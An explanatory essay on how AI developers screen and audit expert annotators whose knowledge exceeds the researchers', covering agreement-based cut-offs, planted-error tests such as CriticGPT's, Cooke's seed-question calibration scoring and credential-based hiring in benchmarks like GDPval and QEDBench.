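# Screening and auditing expert annotators who know more than the researchers

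## Why the researchers' answer key stops working

Annotators are people whom AI developers pay to compare, grade and write answers for AI models. Expert annotators, or domain experts, are hired for their training or experience in a field such as mathematics, medicine, programming, law or science. Developers use the experts' judgements to train and measure models, but the developers' own researchers could not say which answer is right on much of the material. Developers still have to decide whom to hire, whom to keep and whose judgements to believe.

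For years, researchers screened annotators by marking their answers against the researchers' own. This is reasonable when the researcher knows at least as much as the annotator. With experts who know more than the researchers, it predictably rejects the best judges and accepts people who happen to make the same mistakes as the researchers.

### One comparison of two answers

Suppose a user asks a model to prove that there are infinitely many primes, and the model produces two answers. Both start by multiplying the first few primes together and adding one. Answer A claims that the result is always a new prime. Answer B claims only that the result has some prime factor missing from the list. A is crisper but wrong, because 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509. B is sound, and an annotator who reads both records that B is better.

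That record is one piece of preference data. Developers collect such records in bulk. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did it for InstructGPT, an early model that followed users' instructions. Annotators saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them, so a single ranking of nine answers yielded 36 pairs, and the researchers gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts. With these they trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, *r*. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two answers gives the odds that an annotator would prefer one to the other:

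P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

Annotators should pick B half the time when the gap is zero and about 88% of the time when it is 2. In the last step, Ouyang and colleagues trained the language model itself to produce high-scoring answers.

The reward model learns only from the annotators' choices. If they keep choosing A because it reads well, crisp false proofs earn high scores and the language model learns to write them. This is why annotators need to be checked. A gold label is an answer that the checker treats as correct when scoring annotators, and a set of gold labels is an answer key. For the proof above, "B" would be a good gold label because any researcher with a calculator can confirm it.

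### The usual check, and why it once made sense

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers label a small amount of data and favour the annotators whose labels most often match theirs. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors this way. Candidates ranked model answers and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers applied a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own labels on both tasks.

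Early researchers noticed that paid annotators were not delivering what the researchers wanted, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recounts, so they measured the gap by checking annotators' agreement with the researcher. The work mostly involved summaries and story continuations. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), whose annotators came from the data-labelling company Scale AI, concedes that its comparisons have no "unambiguous ground truth", especially between similar outputs. The researchers' wishes are the natural standard when a task has no factually correct answer.

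Even for summaries, researchers often disagreed about the right answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The researchers' agreement with one another fell to about 65% on the hardest pairs and was about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion is a fair way to build an answer key for summaries, because the researchers decide what makes a summary good. But a group that cannot follow a proof could also reach 95% agreement by discussing it, without knowing any more about the proof than before.

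### The better judge fails

Suppose a researcher and an expert answer 100 hard items, each with one right and one wrong answer. The researcher is right on 70% of them and the expert on 95%, and their errors are independent, so an error by one doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong on the same item. Both are right with probability 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. Both are wrong with probability 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, and they agree then too because each item has only one wrong answer. The total probability that they agree is 0.68.

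So the expert matches the key on 68 of 100 items. An 80% cut-off excludes her, and she also falls below InstructGPT's soft cut-off of 75%. She is right in 28 or 29 of the 32 disagreements.

The expert would fail the 80% cut-off even if the errors were not independent. Items that are hard for one person tend to be hard for another, but even if all five of the expert's mistakes fall on items that the researcher also gets wrong, the two agree on at most 70 + 5 = 75 items. A judge who never errs agrees with the key on exactly 70. Anyone who is right on more than 90 of the 100 items must fail an 80% cut-off against this key, however the errors fall, because a score more than 20 items above the researcher's 70 means disagreeing on more than 20 items.

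The annotators who pass are those who make the same mistakes as the researcher. For example, an annotator might be right on 65 of the 70 items the researcher gets right, repeat the researcher's error on 25 of the other 30, and answer the remaining 5 correctly. He would agree with the key on 90 items but be right on 70.

| Annotator | Right, of 100 | Agrees with the key | At an 80% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
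| Never errs | 100 | 70 | fails |
| Expert, independent errors | 95 | 68 | fails |
| Expert, errs only where the researcher errs | 95 | 75 | fails |
| Shares most of the researcher's errors | 70 | 90 | passes |

Agreement with the researcher still rises with an annotator's accuracy, but slowly. If their errors are independent, a researcher of accuracy *r* and an annotator of accuracy *p* agree at a rate of (1 − r) + (2r − 1)p, which for r = 0.7 is 0.3 + 0.4p. An increase in the annotator's accuracy from 70% to 95% then raises agreement only from 58% to 68%, and on a test of 100 items, chance alone shifts the measured rate by about five points either way. A researcher could therefore learn a little by ranking candidates instead of using the cut-off. As the researcher's accuracy falls towards 50%, the slope falls to zero and the ranking becomes noise. If candidates share the researcher's errors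 to different degrees, the ranking can even be reversed, as the table shows.

Lowering the cut-off to 65% would let the expert in, but to choose that figure the researcher would need to know that the key is only 70% correct, and would need a better key to find that out. The obvious fix is to have experts write the key, but their keys also contain errors.

### Agreement, accuracy and consistency

People often use "quality" to mean any of three properties of an annotator. Agreement with the researchers is how often the annotator's labels match theirs. Accuracy is how often the labels are correct. Consistency is how often the same material gets the same label, whether from one annotator on two occasions or from several annotators.

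The literature on training from human feedback mostly measures agreement and consistency. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists two standard screening criteria. The first is agreement among annotators, as a sign of consistent feedback. The second is agreement between annotators and experts, meaning the reference judges whose labels serve as the answer key. Neither measures accuracy unless the reference judges are right. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports its agreement rates in an appendix on the quality of human feedback, which is fair for summaries but would be misleading for proofs.

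Annotators can be consistent without being accurate. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will repeat every verdict, and a team with that habit will be unanimous. The expert from the calculation above would look less consistent, contradicting her own earlier verdict on nearly one item in ten if her mistakes fall at random. Matching the researchers also doesn't guarantee that annotators match one another. Ouyang and colleagues report that their screened annotators agreed among themselves 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, who had taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. These figures show no gain in agreement from screening, though the groups may have differed in too many other ways to conclude that it did harm.

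### What researchers can still decide

The developer still decides questions about what the model is for, however expert the annotators are. The InstructGPT researchers told annotators to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Medical or mathematical knowledge can't show either instruction to be correct or incorrect, so an annotator who ignores one has made a mistake, and a researcher can mark it as one. The same applies to instructions about how long an answer should be, how much it should hedge, or whether a correct proof with a gap ranks above a complete proof that is very hard to read.

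A researcher's label is just one more opinion, and often a less informed one than the annotator's, on whether the gap can be filled, whether the diagnosis fits the symptoms, or whether the code fails on an input that nobody tried.

Real grading mixes the two kinds of question within a single sentence. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a February 2026 CNN report by Gold, follows Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades medical answers. Chiao says she steps in when a response could be misleading, alarmist or unsafe. How alarmed a chatbot should sound is partly a choice of tone, which the developer can write down and test for. Whether a particular child with a cough and a fever needs a doctor is a clinical question. A single agreement score combines the two, so a physician who corrects a medical error in the researchers' answer key loses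 the same mark as one who never read the instructions. Separate scores would at least preserve a usable test of whether annotators followed the instructions.

### The market for experts

The InstructGPT contractors were chosen for being good at spotting harmful or sensitive text. Since about 2024, developers have increasingly hired annotators for their credentials. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who spent six years interviewing data workers, most of them in Venezuela. He describes companies that once sent labelling to low-wage countries and now recruit doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates. Scale AI's labelling platform Remotasks closed in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024, while another of its platforms, Outlier, advertises for US physicians.

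Developers mostly hire through such intermediaries. Reporters cover Mercor the most. It is a San Francisco company that began in recruitment and uses an AI system to interview applicants, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Surge AI supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Gold also names Handshake and Micro1, and cites an estimate by the financial data firm PitchBook of at least $17 billion for the whole industry. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for online data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg.

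Most figures for the speed of growth come from Mercor itself. In February 2026 its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that the company was paying experts more than $1 million a day. By August it was claiming more than $4 million a day across 30,000 contractors, in a New York Times article that The Star ran as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In November Foody claimed in a post on X that annualised gross revenue had gone from $1 million to $3 billion in 27 months, a figure repeated in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion that month, about double the figure of October 2025, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Foody (2026) argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge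 "compounds" as models improve, but this forecast deserves some discount because he sells that knowledge.

Advertised pay varies enormously, even within a profession.

| Work | Advertised pay per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Dermatologist, through Mercor | up to $250 | Mint |
| Physicians, through Mercor | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| US physicians, through Outlier | up to $180 | Infobae |
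| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Lawyers, through Mercor | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Swahili-language work in Tanzania, through Outlier | up to $12.50 | Infobae |
| Tagalog-language work in the Philippines, through Outlier | up to $7.50 | Infobae |

These are advertised rates, and many are maximums. Mercor says it pays an average of $111 an hour, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general, a figure Dagens PS notes Mercor compiled from job sites. Split among 30,000 people, $4 million a day comes to about $133 each. If the $111 average is right, that is little more than an hour's work, so for most of them this is a side job. The plaintiffs in a Texas lawsuit, *White v. Mercor*, allege that the company deducted hours before paying workers, according to Infobae.

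Experts now do more than choose between two answers. A cardiologist on Outlier devises complex cardiac cases, reviews a model's reports on them and ranks its responses. Mercor's experts consult others in their field, write rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria, and then use them to grade answers, Gold reports. Experts also write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, and then correct its answers. These tasks are usually too hard for the researchers who ordered them, too. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who works for Surge AI, said he had constructed problems that he was sure no model would solve within two years, then got an answer from the latest ChatGPT in half an hour, Dagens PS reports. Grechuk then has to judge whether that answer is right, and hardly anyone at the developer can check his judgment.

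## Finding test items whose answers do not depend on the annotator

Researchers can often check part of an answer even when they cannot check all of it. Suppose a model derives a counting formula in two pages of algebra and cites a theorem from a 1998 paper. The researcher may not follow the algebra, but a computer can check the formula against direct counts of small cases, and anyone with access to a library can look up the theorem. Only another mathematician can judge whether the theorem applies and whether the algebra is sound. If an annotator approves the answer even though the formula gives the wrong count for the smallest case, the researcher can catch the mistake without knowing more mathematics than the annotator.

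### Dividing a judgement into checkable parts

Most expert judgements split in a similar way.

| What settles it | Mathematics | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine | small cases of a formula; a formal proof | a dose worked out from body weight | running the program on test inputs |
| A source | whether the cited theorem exists | whether a published guideline recommends the drug | whether the library has the function |
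| Another expert | whether the argument has a gap | whether the guideline suits this patient | whether the design will cope with later changes |

Machine checks also have limits. A program can verify every step of a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean, but somebody still has to judge whether the proved statement is the one the user asked about. Tests of computer programs can also be too weak to catch errors, or faulty in ways that reject correct programs.

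*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) builds this division into 77 research-level problems for testing AI models. Each problem asks for a proof, which the mathematician who wrote the problem grades from 0 to 3. Many also have follow-up questions with a single answer, which a program marks. For example, one problem asks for a formula that counts a certain kind of labelled network, and the follow-ups ask for its value at 3, 8 and 10,000.

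To measure agreement, the team had several mathematicians independently grade the same answers to 43 of the questions, which gave 144 pairwise comparisons. The graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. The second figure is not far above chance, since two graders who each ticked "incorrect logic" at random on 40% of answers would agree on 52% of them. On the 0 to 3 scale, graders gave the same grade 56.2% of the time and were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time.

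The 93.7% agreement should also be discounted somewhat. The grading page shows the author's own solution beside the model's answer, so the figure mostly measures how well mathematicians agree when they can compare a result with a reference. The 70.4% agreement on calculation errors is more surprising, since computers can check many calculations. Where a program can do the check, a developer could use it instead of asking the graders.

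Schmitt and colleagues found that some disagreements between graders arose because the second grader did not know that a result cited by the model existed and applied, and so marked a good solution wrong. A search could have settled whether the result existed, leaving the graders to argue only about whether it applied.

Checkable parts can't replace the whole judgement, however. On the 45 questions with both kinds of score, the follow-up answers and the human grades had a correlation of 0.51, so either score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. On the network problem, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated the first few values correctly, then treated the formula as quadratic without justification, though it is roughly cubic. It still earned credit for the correct value at 3. An annotator who accepted the argument because that value was right would pass a test that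 checked only final answers.

### Do experts check the sources?

An annotator who is supposed to check citations may only glance at them. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, looked for evidence of how experts treat citations in two preference datasets. They used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which 102 researchers chose between pairs of model answers to scientific questions, and 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, made by 31 PhD-level annotators. They then estimated how an answer's citations were related to its chance of winning, holding its length and content constant.

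Experts in both collections favoured answers that drew on more varied sources but had fewer citations overall. In SciArena these effects were small. An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win for each standard deviation added to its lead in source variety, and 3.5 points less likely for each standard deviation added to its lead in number of citations. In ResearchQA, experts also penalised answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list, by about 10 points per standard deviation.

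This last result may not show that the annotators were careful, because an annotator can spot a missing entry in a reference list without opening a single source. The annotators had access to the sources, but the study did not measure whether they read them. Its results are also correlations, so the experts may have been reacting to something else that goes along with a messy reference list. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts sometimes judge citations lazily, and they suggest written criteria and tools that display the cited passage.

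A direct test is to alter an answer's citations and see who notices. Hou and colleagues tried this on four AI judges, but not on people. The judges chose an answer less often after the team had put wrong years in its reference list or scrambled the titles. To test experts, a researcher could replace one reference in an answer with a real paper on the same subject that does not support the claim, then ask them to review the answer. She would know about the fault because she put it there, and she would need to have read only the substitute paper.

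### Planted errors

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI planted errors in code on a large scale when it built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to critique other models' answers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT answers that consisted largely of Python code. They explained each bug in writing, as if they had caught it while reviewing a colleague's code. They also ran a model critic on the altered code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers did not enforce this last rule strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both themselves and the critics to find.

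Other contractors then reviewed the altered code without being told where the bug was. They came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each item. They caught substantially fewer of the planted bugs than either CriticGPT or the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments, then because they didn't know particular Python libraries well enough, and then because the bugs were difficult. They add that some people could surely have beaten the models, but that these reviewers were typical of the experienced contractors OpenAI used.

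For screening, the reviewers' credentials and effort revealed little about the quality of their reviews. Reviewers with five years of Python experience spent 50 minutes on each item and still missed many of the planted bugs. Explanations of the bugs, written beforehand, made it possible to identify what each review had missed.

The same team also ran CriticGPT on a large number of training answers already rated "flawless" by an annotator, most of which were not code. Where it reported a problem, they asked a contractor to recheck the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating was similarly low only 6% of the time.

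These two figures don't give the true error rate. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and a confident critique can lead a reviewer to see a fault that isn't there. But the team counted hundreds of apparent faults, and if the critiques were right, another contractor from the same pool would have missed most of them when checking the answers again.

### What the planter must know

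Planting an error is easier than finding one. Someone who reverses an inequality sign in a sorting program can run the program and see it fail, while the reviewer has to find the sign among a hundred lines. But the person planting the error has to be sure that the change makes the answer wrong, which is difficult when no machine can confirm it. Changing an upper bound in a proof from n² to n³ makes the bound weaker, but it is still true. Any physician will notice a drug dose multiplied by ten, but a dose raised by a fifth may still be within the normal range. Planting subtle errors in proofs and diagnoses therefore usually requires an expert.

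Planting errors still requires an expert, but she makes a much narrower claim than an expert who writes the answer key. She states that one line is false and explains why, and a second expert can check that explanation quickly. A gold label for the whole answer also depends on everything else in it. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more on whether a critique mentioned a specified bug than on other questions, such as whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They also found that contractors tended to overrate bug descriptions they wrote themselves, so someone other than the planter should decide whether an annotator has found the error.

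A test made up only of altered answers would reward annotators for complaining, because an annotator who objects to every line will find every planted error. Similarly, the models in the OpenAI study that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, and CriticGPT's reviews contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the human reviews did. Annotators therefore have to see unaltered answers as well. But an unaltered answer may contain a real error that nobody has noticed, so the researcher can't count every objection to it as a false alarm.

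A researcher can plant an error in one line of an answer, give the altered version to some annotators at random and the original to the others, and count only objections to that line. If 80% object to the altered line and 10% object to the original, the change accounts for the 70-point difference, whatever else may be wrong with the answer. To score one person, the researcher needs many such items, about half of them altered, and even then the score will be rough. An annotator who would find 80% of errors in the long run can easily find anywhere from 14 to 18 out of 20.

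Annotators can also give the test to a chatbot. OpenAI's rule that the critic must miss a bug at least once in three attempts offers little protection against this. A bug that a model finds two times out of three has a 70% chance of meeting the rule, but an annotator who asks the same model three times has a 96% chance of getting at least one critique that mentions it. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so errors that were hard for CriticGPT may be easy for an annotator's chatbot today.

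### Planted and natural errors

People who find planted errors well may be worse at finding the errors models really make. McAleese and colleagues compared their planted bugs with bugs that annotators had found in ChatGPT's code during ordinary work. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder to catch. But the comparison is skewed because somebody had already caught all the natural bugs in it. Nobody knows how the planted bugs compare with the natural ones that everyone missed, which a developer would most like its annotators to find.

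CriticGPT learned mostly from planted bugs and, relative to ChatGPT, did better on them than on natural ones. The researchers found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Annotators could become similarly selective if they find out what the planted errors look like, especially if their pay depends on finding them. For example, if planters favour reversed signs and missing edge cases, annotators will look for those and read the rest of the answer less closely.

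Researchers can test annotators on natural errors by scoring them against a machine check that the annotators cannot use. In a smaller experiment, OpenAI's team sampled many ChatGPT solutions to contest programming problems and used the test suites to sort them into those that passed and those that failed. Contractors were then shown one of each and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running any code. The errors were the model's own, and the researchers knew the answer without having to understand the programs. The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so the method can produce items that experienced programmers get wrong.

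Test items whose answers don't depend on the annotator exist only where a machine can check the answer, but developers need annotators most where it can't. Screening with these items therefore assumes that people who do well on questions with known answers also do well on questions whose answers are unknown. Risk analysts have relied on the same assumption since the late 1980s and have collected a fair amount of evidence about it.

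### Seed questions in Cooke's classical model

Governments sometimes need numbers that nobody can measure in time, such as how far a melting ice sheet will raise the sea. Roger Cooke, then at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for such cases that he called the classical model. Analysts ask a panel of experts both questions of interest, which nobody can answer yet, and seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) defines seed questions as ones to which the analyst has the answers and the experts do not. According to Cooke and Goossens, analysts use the seed questions to measure each expert's performance, set each expert's weight, and check the combined assessment.

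Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example from a study of food-borne illness. The analysts told 48 experts that 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had been tested for *Salmonella* in the United States in 2016, and asked how many were positive. The answer was 200, while the experts' best estimates averaged 533. The analysts can mark this question using only the test records, even if they know far less about *Salmonella* than the experts.

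For each seed, experts usually give three numbers: the values they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The calibration score measures how well the expert's stated confidence matches what happened. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula. If N is the number of seeds, *s* the share of true values that landed in a bin and *p* the share that should have, then

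T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s / p)

T is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they differ more. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Analysts look it up in a standard chi-squared table, using three degrees of freedom.

The information score measures how narrow the expert's answers are. For each seed, the analyst sets a range of plausible values and calculates the share of that range, *r*, that each bin covers. The seed's score is the sum of p × ln(p / r) over the bins, and the information score is the average over all the seeds. The expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off.

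Suppose the true answers to 20 seeds are percentages spread evenly between 0 and 100. A candidate who knows nothing about the subject answers "5, 50, 95" every time. One true value falls below 5, nine fall between 5 and 50, nine between 50 and 95, and one above 95, so his calibration is perfect. But his bins cover exactly 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the range from 0 to 100, so each logarithm is ln(1) and his information score is zero.

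Now suppose two experts give answers such as "30, 40, 50", with 20 points between the low and high values. One judges her own uncertainty correctly. The other is overconfident, so eight of the 20 true values fall outside his limits instead of the expected two.

| Candidate | True values in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing, always "5, 50, 95" | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
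| Well-calibrated expert | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Overconfident expert | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.15 | 0.007 |

The same trick works on comparisons of model answers. If annotators must estimate how likely B is to be better than A, and B is better in half the pairs, an annotator who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their ratings don't show which answer is better in any pair.

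The overconfident expert's product of 0.007 shows how much miscalibration lowers an expert's score. Calibration scores vary far more between experts than information scores do. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reviewed 33 studies in which the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst's. Fewer than a third of the experts in these studies were statistically accurate, Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation*. Analysts had chosen these people for their expertise, so a professional reputation is evidently a poor guide to whether someone knows the limits of their knowledge.

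### Do seed scores predict performance on other questions?

An early experiment suggests that the scores reflect expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke and Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students, and the teachers did significantly better on both scores when the questions were technical. A developer choosing among annotators faces a harder problem, because every applicant may be an expert.

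The bigger claim is that weighting experts by their scores on the seed questions works better than weighting them equally, as it did in 44 of 45 early studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* objects that the analysts judged the result on the same seed questions that set the weights, and with the same formula.

Later studies answered half of this objection by holding some seeds back. Colson and Cooke set the experts' weights using 80% of the seeds in each study and tested them on the remaining 20%. These weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Cooke and colleagues extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts, and weighting did better in 42. The gain came entirely from narrower answers. On the held-back seeds, the weighted combination was slightly worse calibrated than the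 equal one, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54.

Other researchers found less favourable results for weighting. Clemen, who first raised the question, removed one seed at a time and predicted it from the rest. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but no significant difference in a later analysis of 40.

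Colson and Cooke reply that removing one seed at a time is biased against weighting, using a coin as an example. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and their combined forecast for tails is 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the combined forecast for tails drops to 32%. The test then scores that forecast against the removed tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the forecast for heads to 32%. This bias is real, and holding back larger groups of seeds reduces it. But Cooke co-wrote both favourable reviews, and they still judge success by the model's own formula, so the other half of the objection stands.

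Another result from Cooke and colleagues is more directly relevant to hiring. They tested whether high scores reflect the expert or luck by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel. If high scores were luck, the shuffled panels would look much like the real ones. Instead, the best experts in the real panels scored higher, and the gaps between members were wider, than shuffling could plausibly produce. The odds against this happening by chance were between a million and a trillion to one.

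This is good evidence that experts who do well on some seeds tend to do well on other seeds on the same subject. The pattern may reflect how they state confidence more than what they know about the field, since the calibration score dominates and an expert who always gives narrow limits will always fail. Knowing which annotators overstate their confidence is still useful to a developer. But the experts in these studies were estimating quantities, such as how many beef samples tested positive, which is a different skill from finding the gap in a proof. A developer would have to test whether seed scores also predict skill at finding errors, for example by checking whether annotators with good seed scores find more planted errors.

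Developers would also need many seeds. The panels that Colson and Cooke reviewed answered between 7 and 17 each. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites Clemen's view that the method probably needs more than 10. It also cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a 0.1 difference in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. A short seed test can expose a wildly overconfident candidate, but it can't rank two good ones.

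Related seeds give less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If 20 seeds all concern hospital admissions in one unusual winter, an expert who was surprised by that winter will miss many of them, and the formula will count one surprise as many independent mistakes. In simulations by Calleo, a cut-off meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the seeds were related. In three real studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 seeds carried as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones, although the exact figures depend on how one models the relationship between seeds. Adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping, so a developer testing programmers should spread the seeds over many libraries and kinds of task.

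## Choosing experts without being able to mark their work

Developers have to hire experts before they can test them on seed questions or planted errors, and much of the experts' later work will be on questions that no such test covers. In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree about something the layperson can't judge. He suggested five kinds of evidence, which later philosophers have used as a template, according to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024). Each kind of evidence has a counterpart in hiring.

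| Goldman's evidence | Screening step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How well the experts argue and answer each other | Work samples with written explanations | A wrong answer comes with a persuasive explanation |
| Whether other experts agree | Review by others in the field | The reviewers follow one another |
| How those who certify expertise rate them | Verifying degrees, licences and past jobs | The degree is real but in the wrong subfield |
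| Their interests and biases | Conflict checks | The whole field shares the bias |
| Their track record | Results on earlier tasks | Nobody could mark the earlier tasks either |

Goldman put most hope in track records. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can check on the day whether the prediction was right. Seed questions use the same idea. Outsiders can rarely check the grade for a proof this way, so developers have to rely on the rest of the list.

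### Whom to trust first

Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria do pick out reliable experts, but argues that it takes expertise to apply them well. Someone who answers every objection smoothly may just be a practised debater. Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they are suitably independent of one another, but scientists rely on colleagues' work all the time, and judging how much reliance is healthy in a given field takes detailed knowledge of that field. Levy concludes that the criteria only extend trust that people already have, so they lead to good sources only for people who already trust the right ones.

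His examples are mostly public disputes, such as those over climate change, in which citizens have to guess whether experts reached their views independently. A developer can arrange for independence by stopping two experts from seeing each other's work. Unlike a citizen, it can also conceal who wrote an answer and mix in tasks with known answers.

Whether reviewers work independently matters a lot. Suppose half of all submitted work is sound, and a reviewer approves 90% of sound work and 30% of flawed work. Her approval raises the chance that a piece is sound from 50% to 75%. Approval by a second, equally good reviewer who worked alone raises it to 90%. If the second reviewer goes along with the first, it stays at 75%.

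Levy's argument still applies to the developer's first few experts, because somebody has to pick them, usually a researcher who can't mark their work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI dealt with this when building a test of whether AI models can do professional work. OpenAI had professionals in 44 occupations write 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. At first the researchers read every task and looked for people who consistently wrote good ones. They trained these people as reviewers, then trained the best reviewers as lead reviewers, who found and promoted others. The researchers kept checking samples of what the reviewers approved.

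This is a sensible way to grow a large team from a small one, and a researcher can often tell whether a task is clear and realistic without being able to do it. But each promotion passes on the preferences of whoever made it. Suppose half of the applicants share a habit with the people choosing them, such as a taste for long answers, and this makes them twice as likely to be chosen. The odds that a person has the habit then double with every round of selection, so two-thirds of the experts hired would have it, as would four-fifths of the reviewers and eight-ninths of the lead reviewers. OpenAI's researchers may have chosen on much better grounds, but the members of a team selected this way would seem to agree with each other whether their shared habit was good or bad.

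As a precaution, an outside expert whom the original screeners did not choose could review a random sample of rejected applicants. Otherwise, screeners who reject people for disagreeing with them never find out that some of those people were right.

Each task in GDPval went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. The reviewers came mostly from the original pool of experts, and the writers revised tasks between rounds in response to comments. This process is a good way to improve a task, but five approvals gathered this way are much weaker evidence than five from strangers working alone.

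### The right degree in the wrong subfield

OpenAI required at least four years of professional experience in the occupation and a CV that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks. The experts averaged 14 years of experience, and each occupation had at least five experts.

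These requirements rule out many unsuitable people, but each occupation covers many specialties. A tax lawyer and a patent lawyer hold the same licence, and a dermatologist and a cardiologist are both physicians. Mathematicians are at least as specialised. In IMProofBench, for example, there were graders who didn't know a cited result.

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) matched people to questions more finely. They wanted to compare how AI models and experts grade university-level proofs, so they recruited 48 evaluators in mathematics and theoretical computer science and assigned them only problems in fields where they had published. The 272 problems came from ten areas, including combinatorics, number theory and differential equations, and five AI models attempted each one. Where possible, two evaluators graded each problem independently, and a third settled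 disagreements. The grading took more than 1,000 hours, or about 45 minutes for each of the roughly 1,360 proofs.

Publications are useful to a researcher who doesn't know the subject, because other mathematicians have already reviewed them and anyone can read the titles. But the minimum qualification in QEDBench was PhD-level coursework, and someone with only that may have published little or nothing. This probably did little harm, because the problems were at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Publications would be a less reliable guide for research questions, where two people who publish on graph theory may be unable to follow each other's papers.

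A developer could also show each applicant 20 sample items, some of them well outside her field, and ask which ones she would decline to grade. An applicant who accepts all 20 either has extraordinarily broad expertise or is unwilling to admit what she doesn't know. The developer would have to pay people the same whether they accept or decline items, because otherwise people would soon learn to accept everything.

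### What a work sample can show

An applicant can show how she works by comparing two answers and explaining her choice. A researcher can check the parts of the explanation that a source or a program can settle, and can also see whether it makes specific claims. "The argument lacks rigour" could apply to almost any proof, but another expert could confirm or refute "line 12 divides by a number that may be zero" in a minute.

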